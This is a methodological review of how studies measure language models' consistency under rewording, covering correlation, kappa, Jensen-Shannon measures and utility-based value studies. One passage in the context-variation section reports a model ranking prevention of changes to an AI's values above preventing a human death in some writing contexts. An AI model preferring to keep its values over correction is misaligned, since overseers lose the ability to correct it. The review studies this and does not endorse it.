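Studies that compare whole models face the same choice between order and size. *AlienBench* (Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen, 2026) asked ten models to describe a creature from an alien planet. Three other language models judged how many of ten features, such as locomotion and reproduction, differed in kind from those of animals on Earth, giving each description a score from 0 to 10. The study then repeated the test with five rewordings of the prompt.

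Across the 15 pairs of wordings, the Spearman correlation between the models' mean scores ranged from 0.58 to 0.97, with a median of 0.75. The mean absolute difference in those scores ranged from 0.49 to 2.38 points, with a median of 1.21.

Either measure would be misleading by itself. One rewording, which began "Picture an organism that lives on a planet other than Earth", raised every model's score, by 2.38 points on average, but the ranking stayed close to the original, with a correlation of 0.88. Another asked the models to envision a creature on an alien world. Scores changed by only 0.67 points on average, but the correlation was 0.66, because several models had similar original scores. The word "organism" also covers plants and microbes, so the first rewording may have changed the task as well as the wording.

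Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen used a permutation test to check which correlations exceeded chance. They shuffled the model names under one wording 10,000 times and took the upper limit of the middle 95% of correlations, which was between 0.63 and 0.66. They report that 23 of 30 comparisons exceeded the limit, but this counts each of the 15 pairs twice, because they ran the test in both directions. Eleven pairs exceeded the limit both times, one did so once, and three never did.

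The researchers also decided in advance to call two wordings stable only if the correlation was at least 0.9 and the difference was at most 1 point. Only one pair met both conditions. The requirement may have been too strict, because each model produced only ten descriptions per rewording and the paper reports no same-wording baseline for this test.

The published standard deviations allow a rough estimate of the sampling noise. If replies vary as much under the rewordings as under the original prompt, noise alone would produce an average difference of about 0.5 points between the original, which had 30 descriptions per model, and a rewording with ten. The most stable pair differed by 0.49 points. Two sets of ten descriptions from an identical prompt would have a Pearson correlation of only about 0.84 between the models' mean scores, so the correlation would often fall below 0.9 even if the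 prompt didn't change. Wording therefore has a smaller effect than the median correlation of 0.75 suggests, although the 2.38-point shift is far too large to be noise.

### When only the chosen answers are known

If an interface returns only one answer per wording, a study can still count how often the answers agree. Faghih and colleagues report several such counts for the same data. *Mode share* is the share of wordings that produce the most common result for a question, averaged over questions. The *mismatch rate* is the share of questions on which the original wording gives a different result from the majority of wordings. They also report the probability that two wordings drawn at random disagree, and the share of questions with any disagreement at all. On the mathematical problems in GSM8K, these were:

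| Measure | Qwen-3 0.6B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mode share | 84% | 95% |
| Mismatch rate | 18% | 3% |
| Two random wordings disagree | 23% | 8% |
| Any disagreement | 48% | 15% |

GPT-4.1 could therefore be reported as 3% or 15% inconsistent. Both figures are based only on whether each answer was correct, so two different wrong answers count as agreement.

Mode share is the hardest of these to interpret because its lowest plausible value isn't zero. A model that chose randomly between two equally likely results would have an average mode share of 75% with two wordings and 64% with nine, which is roughly the number of wordings per question here. Mode shares from studies with different numbers of wordings are therefore not comparable.

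A model can also score highly by nearly always giving the same response. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Qwen-2.5 7B had a mode share of 98.2% and a mismatch rate of 1.8%. It declined to answer 97.1% of the original questions and got 0.4% right.

*Fleiss' kappa*, written κ, corrects for this. Suppose there are N questions with n wordings each, and n_ij wordings of question i produce answer j. The observed agreement is the share of pairs of wordings with the same answer. The expected agreement is the probability that two answers drawn at random from the whole dataset match:

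$$P_o = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\sum_j n_{ij}^2 - n}{n(n-1)}, \qquad P_e = \sum_j \left(\frac{1}{Nn}\sum_{i=1}^{N} n_{ij}\right)^2, \qquad \kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Suppose 85% of pairs agree. If the model says "yes" half the time, P_e is 0.5 and κ is 0.70. If it says "yes" 90% of the time, P_e is 0.82 and κ is 0.17. For confident answers, mean r has the same form as κ but always uses 1/K in place of P_e, which is the value P_e would have if the model had no overall preference. In κ, P_e is the agreement expected between answers to unrelated questions, which the permutation test with shuffled questions estimates. κ is undefined for a model that always gives the same answer.

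When two wordings get "yes" equally often, κ equals the Pearson correlation between their yes-or-no answers across questions. It therefore also depends on how much the answers vary from question to question. If "yes" is the right answer to 95% of the questions, a model can have a low κ even if it seldom changes its answer between wordings.

In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) used κ to test models that grade text, for example by deciding whether a reply in a conversation is understandable. Five models graded the same material with an original prompt and four rewordings, at a temperature close to 0. The average κ across rewordings was 0.40, ranging from 0.34 for Llama 3.3 to 0.47 for Kimi-K2.5. Across five runs of an identical prompt, it was 0.89. The paper's text reports a drop to 0.24 rather than the 0.40 in its results table, and does not explain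 the difference.

Yes-or-no tasks show why the correction matters. The judges gave identical verdicts on 32% of yes-or-no items and 14% of rating-scale items, but κ was lower for the yes-or-no tasks (0.21 compared with 0.28). On rating scales, κ is limited because it counts a change from 4 to 5 as a complete disagreement, just like a change from 1 to 5.

The same-wording baseline depends heavily on temperature. When Subasic and colleagues ran identical prompts at a temperature of 0.7, κ fell from 0.89 to 0.39, almost exactly their average across rewordings near temperature 0. Someone who tested rewordings only at 0.7 could easily blame the wording for disagreement that sampling alone would cause.

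They also had ten people grade 650 items using the same reworded instructions, and κ was 0.80. This suggests that people are much less sensitive to the rewordings than the models are. But when annotators rated whether pairs of prompts asked for the same evaluation, the average rating was only 76 out of 100, so some of the models' disagreement may come from real differences between the instructions.

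## Three studies of values and preferences, and what their measures could show

Because questions about values have no answer key, many researchers measure consistency instead of accuracy. They assume that a model whose answer depends on the wording has no stable value. Three prominent studies of consistency each rely mainly on one family of measure, and each measure leaves out something relevant to the study's main claim.

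### Distance from a central distribution

Moore and colleagues gave models such as Llama 3 and GPT-4o about 8,000 questions in four languages, covering more than 300 topics. They converted each answer into a probability of supporting or opposing the topic. Then they measured how much the answers differed across paraphrases of the same question and across different questions on the same topic. They also asked 165 people the controversial American questions.

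Their measure starts from the *centroid*, the distribution with the smallest total Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) from all the answers p⁽¹⁾ to p⁽ⁿ⁾:

$$c = \arg\min_{q} \sum_{w=1}^{n} \text{JSD}\!\left(q,\, p^{(w)}\right)$$

The score is the average divergence between the centroid and the answers, so 0 means all the answers are identical. Suppose a model supports a topic with certainty in four wordings and opposes it with certainty in a fifth. The plain average of the five distributions is (0.80, 0.20), but the centroid is (0.94, 0.06), because JSD draws it toward the majority.

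The paper puts the highest possible score at about 0.46 for two options and 0.56 for three. The printed formula instead gives 0.22 and 0.32 nats when answers given with certainty split evenly among the options. The paper's figures match the square roots of these values, so the software probably returned the Jensen-Shannon distance. On that scale, the model with one dissenting answer in five scores 0.27, more than half the maximum.

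Large models were about as consistent as people or more so, both across paraphrases and within topics. For controversial American topics in English, the scores within topics were:

| | Mean | Most consistent topic | Least consistent topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.29 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3, base model | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.20 |

The comparison is slightly unfair to people, because they could only pick an answer, while the models' answers were probabilities. A person who switches sides on half the questions scores 0.46, but a model that switches equally often with a confidence of 0.80 scores only 0.23. Moore and colleagues acknowledge this bias. When they instead used the entropy of the chosen answers, which ignores confidence, the gap between people and models narrowed.

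Their other main finding is that base models, which haven't yet been trained to be assistants, are mostly more consistent than the fine-tuned versions. Flat answers could explain this, as they explained Pythia's low KL divergences. A model that gives "support" a probability of 0.67 on half the questions and 0.33 on the other half changes sides constantly, yet it scores 0.12, the same as the Llama 3 base model's mean. Reversals at a confidence of 0.60 score 0.07 and reversals at 0.77 score 0.20, and these two scores span the base model's whole range.

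Flatness would also explain why the base model's scores vary so little between topics. A model that spreads its probability almost evenly across the answers can't score very high, and small fluctuations keep it from scoring 0. A model that puts nearly all its probability on one answer scores 0 on topics where that answer never changes and close to 0.46 where it often does. Moore and colleagues describe the base models as "consistently consistent", but models that hardly favor any answer could produce the same pattern.

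The explanation remains untested. The appendix reports an entropy, but it measures how the top answers split between the options across questions, not how spread out each answer distribution is. Anyone with the recorded probabilities could settle whether the explanation is right by calculating the average entropy of the individual answer distributions.

The paper is also unclear about whether fine-tuning made Llama 3 more consistent across paraphrases. One sentence describes the fine-tuned model as about 33% "less" consistent than its base model, but contrasts it with all the other chat models, which were more inconsistent than their base models. A figure caption also describes Llama 3 as the exception to the rule that base models are more consistent. The sentence therefore probably should have read "less inconsistent", which would make fine-tuned Llama 3 more consistent than its base model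 across paraphrases but less consistent within topics.

### Correlating 500 utilities

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) make the much stronger claim that language models have coherent value systems and that these become more coherent as models grow. They listed 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer. They presented each pair in both orders, usually ten times each.

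From these choices they estimated a *utility* for every outcome, a number that is higher the more the model prefers it. Each utility has a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the probability of choosing x over y is

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a difference of 0 into a probability of 0.5 and a large positive difference into one near 1.

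To test whether the utilities depend on the form of the question, they repeated the procedure with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini in seven languages and with typing errors and altered punctuation. They also tried other phrasings, such as "Which of these choices would you select?", and other option labels, such as Red and Blue. In another test, they placed the question after a long software engineering task. For each pair of versions, they calculated Pearson's r between the two lists of mean utilities. They present the results as heatmaps, describe the correlations as high throughout, and compare them with a baseline of randomly generated utilities. r also stayed above 0.99 when they changed the sampling temperature.

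Chance is very unlikely to produce such values. When answers are unrelated, the standard deviation of r falls from 0.58 with four options to 0.045 with 500 outcomes, so even an r of 0.2 would be hard to attribute to chance.

However, it is easy to correlate better than random utilities do, because any two sensible rankings of these outcomes will correlate. Almost anyone would rather receive a kayak than see an asteroid devastate the Earth. When Mazeika and colleagues had a model answer in the role of various politicians, the utilities for Bernie Sanders had a correlation of 0.13 with those for Donald Trump and 0.98 with those for Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a political ally. Even if a model's utilities in English and Arabic had a correlation of 0.98, they could therefore differ as much as the utilities for these two allies.

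A more demanding baseline would be the correlation between different models asked in the same words. The paper finds that capable models have similar utilities. If GPT-4o's utilities in Arabic were no closer to its utilities in English than another model's were, the high correlation would reflect preferences that most models share.

The wide range of outcomes also raises r, as the varied set of questions did in the previous section. If noise leaves r at 0.96 across all the outcomes, the same noise would reduce r to 0.5 among similar outcomes whose utilities have a fifth of the standard deviation.

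r can equal 1 even when a model's preferences are uniformly weaker in one language than in another. Suppose a model chooses x over y 95% of the time, and that in another language all the differences between its mean utilities shrink to a tenth while every σ stays the same. It now chooses x only 57% of the time and is close to indifferent about most pairs, but r is exactly 1. Larger values of σ could produce the same loss of confidence, since the formula depends only on the ratio, and a correlation of the means would not reflect that either. Mazeika and colleagues plot the average confidence of each model's choices. Reporting it for each language and phrasing too would show whether the preferences weaken.

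A high r is also weak evidence for the paper's most quoted results, its exchange rates. One of these is that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. To get these rates, the researchers fitted a curve U(N) = a ln N + b to the utility of N lives in each country, then found the numbers of lives with equal utility. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate is

$$\frac{N_1}{N_2} = e^{(b_2 - b_1)/a}$$

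The exponential makes the rate very sensitive to small changes. If a is 0.3 and a new wording moves one country's b by 0.2, the exchange rate nearly doubles. But if this shift affects only ten of the 500 outcomes, and the utilities have a standard deviation of 1, r stays above 0.999.

### Fifteen countries in five contexts

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) criticise *Utility Engineering* for a different reason, which is that its checks covered only incidental changes to the prompt, including unrelated text placed before the question. People use models for particular tasks, and the task may affect which option a model chooses.

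To test this, they asked five models to compare 15 countries two at a time on six traits. Four were subjective, such as which country has better "vibes", and two were objective, democracy and life expectancy. The models answered the question either on its own or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. They ran each comparison 20 times in both orders, and the main test used only the choices that stayed the same when the order was reversed, about 80% of them.

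The study is especially useful because it also measured the effects of rewording and temperature on one of the models, Llama-3.3-70B. The last column below is the number of significant results that chance alone would produce at the 5% level:

| What changed | Comparisons | Significant | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | 30 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Temperature | 150 | 8 | 7.5 |
| Context | 60 | 22 | 3 |

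Context clearly had an effect, while temperature had no detectable effect. Rewording may not have had one either, because three or more significant results out of 30 would occur by chance about 19% of the time if the comparisons were independent. The test adds up changes over all 105 pairs of countries, so opposite changes can cancel out, and it may have missed some real effects of wording or context.

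A Spearman correlation alone would have been much harder to interpret. If two contexts ranked the countries with a ρ of 0.95, readers couldn't tell whether that was unusually low without knowing the ρ that rewording alone produces. Quite different changes can also produce the same ρ. If one country falls five places and the five below it each move up one, ρ is 0.946 and the average shift is 0.67 places. If six countries move by two places and six others by one, ρ is also 0.946, but the average shift is 1.2 places. A study that ranks countries should therefore report both ρ and the average shift in places, for rewordings as well as for contexts.

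Counts of significant results depend on the amount of data, and with 4,200 answers per trait and context, even a small shift can be significant. Trhlik and colleagues give a better idea of the size of the shifts by comparing the average ranks of countries in the Global North and the Global South. On subjective traits, the gap between the two groups varied by an average of 1.9 places across contexts, compared with 0.4 on objective traits. All five models ranked the North more favourably when asked the bare question than on average across contexts. An audit that used only the bare question would therefore find more bias toward the North than a model shows in some other uses.

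They then ran a smaller version of the utility experiment, with 50 outcomes. The average ρ between contexts was 0.96, which seems to support Mazeika and colleagues, though with 50 outcomes it corresponds to a typical (root-mean-square) shift of about four places in rank. For 60.8% of outcomes, the rank differed significantly between at least two contexts. That percentage grows with the number of contexts, and only 21.9% of the individual comparisons were significant.

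Most of the stability comes from differences between categories, such as nuclear war and a gift of money, which every model distinguishes. Among the 14 outcomes about saving lives in different regions, the average ρ fell to 0.88, and the lowest value was 0.42, for Qwen. Claims about how models value people from different countries are based on these outcomes. For example, when writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other three contexts.

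Trhlik and colleagues also report that exchange rates changed by a median factor of 2.47 between the contexts with the highest and lowest values. This doesn't directly test the rate of ten American lives to one Japanese life, because they divided the utility of one outcome by that of another, whereas Mazeika and colleagues looked for quantities with equal utility. A ratio of utilities becomes unstable when the denominator is close to zero, which may be why one pair in twenty changed by a factor of 38 or more. The main results include no same-wording baseline for these ratios, so it is unclear how much of the median is sampling noise.

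Changing the context is different from paraphrasing the question. Someone who asks for a Reddit post may want a different answer from someone who asks for a news article, and a model that adjusts to this could be responding appropriately. The study can't distinguish a change in a model's preferences from a change in its prediction of what the user wants.

### A model that ignores the question

All three studies treat stable answers as a sign of stable values, but a model that ignores the question, for example by always answering "yes", also gives perfectly stable answers.

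Moore and colleagues found that models tended to say "yes". Their within-topic scores partly guard against this bias, because "yes" sometimes means opposition. "Yes" means support for euthanasia in three of the five questions about it, such as whether it should be legal, and opposition in the other two, such as whether it could be misused. A model that always said "yes" would score 0.44 on euthanasia but 0 on women's rights, where "yes" always means support. Llama 3 scored about 0.4 and 0.

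Llama 3 probably wasn't just saying "yes", despite that striking match. Income inequality was among the most consistent topics across models, even though one question asks whether the current level is acceptable and most of the others ask whether it is a problem that needs action. When the researchers repeated their analysis using only questions where "yes" means support, the models' overall scores barely changed, whereas a model that always said "yes" would have become perfectly consistent. The high score on euthanasia may simply reflect the questions, since someone can support legalising it and still think it could be misused.

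The two studies of pairwise choices present every pair in both orders, which detects a preference for one letter. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to choose A, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to choose B. Mazeika and colleagues treat this as an expression of indifference, and averaging the two orders turns it into a probability of 0.5. But presenting both orders doesn't detect a model that reads the options and ignores what the question asks about them. Asking which outcome the model would rather *avoid* could test for this, because a model that attends to the question should reverse its ranking, bringing r close to −1. The country study could compare rankings between traits, because a model that ranks countries in exactly the same order by life expectancy and by the beauty of their people is probably ignoring the trait.

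*Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) includes this kind of check. Some tests use simulated cases where the correct probability of each possible state can be calculated from the evidence. Dixon paraphrases and reorders the evidence, which shouldn't change the answer, and tests whether the answer does change when parts of the evidence are omitted or contradicted. According to the paper, the estimates from two models were largely stable under paraphrase and responded appropriately to omissions and contradictions, but the order of the evidence also affected them.

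Dixon compares probabilities only after grouping phrases that mean the same thing. In an invented medical example, a model gives "urgent review" a probability of 0.45 and "immediate escalation" 0.15 under one prompt, then 0.20 and 0.40 under a rewording. The top phrase changes and a quarter of the probability moves, but the total for urgent action stays at 0.60. Counting this as an answer flip would be a mistake, because the patient would get the same treatment.

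A simple version of the test works for ordinary multiple-choice questions. Changing "Earth" to "Mars" in the question about the Earth's atmosphere, with the same options, makes carbon dioxide the right answer. The paraphrase at the start of this report moved 0.15 of the probability. If the change to Mars moves 0.86, from (0.70, 0.20, 0.06, 0.04) to (0.05, 0.02, 0.03, 0.90), the model is responding far more to the meaning than to the wording. If the change to Mars also moves only 0.15, the model's consistency on the original question is very weak evidence that it responds to meaning.

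For opinions, one can instead reverse the question, for example by asking whether euthanasia should be illegal rather than legal. A model that gave "yes" a probability of 0.90 should then give it about 0.10. A model that gave "yes" 0.50 should still give it about 0.50, so the reversal can't show whether that model has understood the question.
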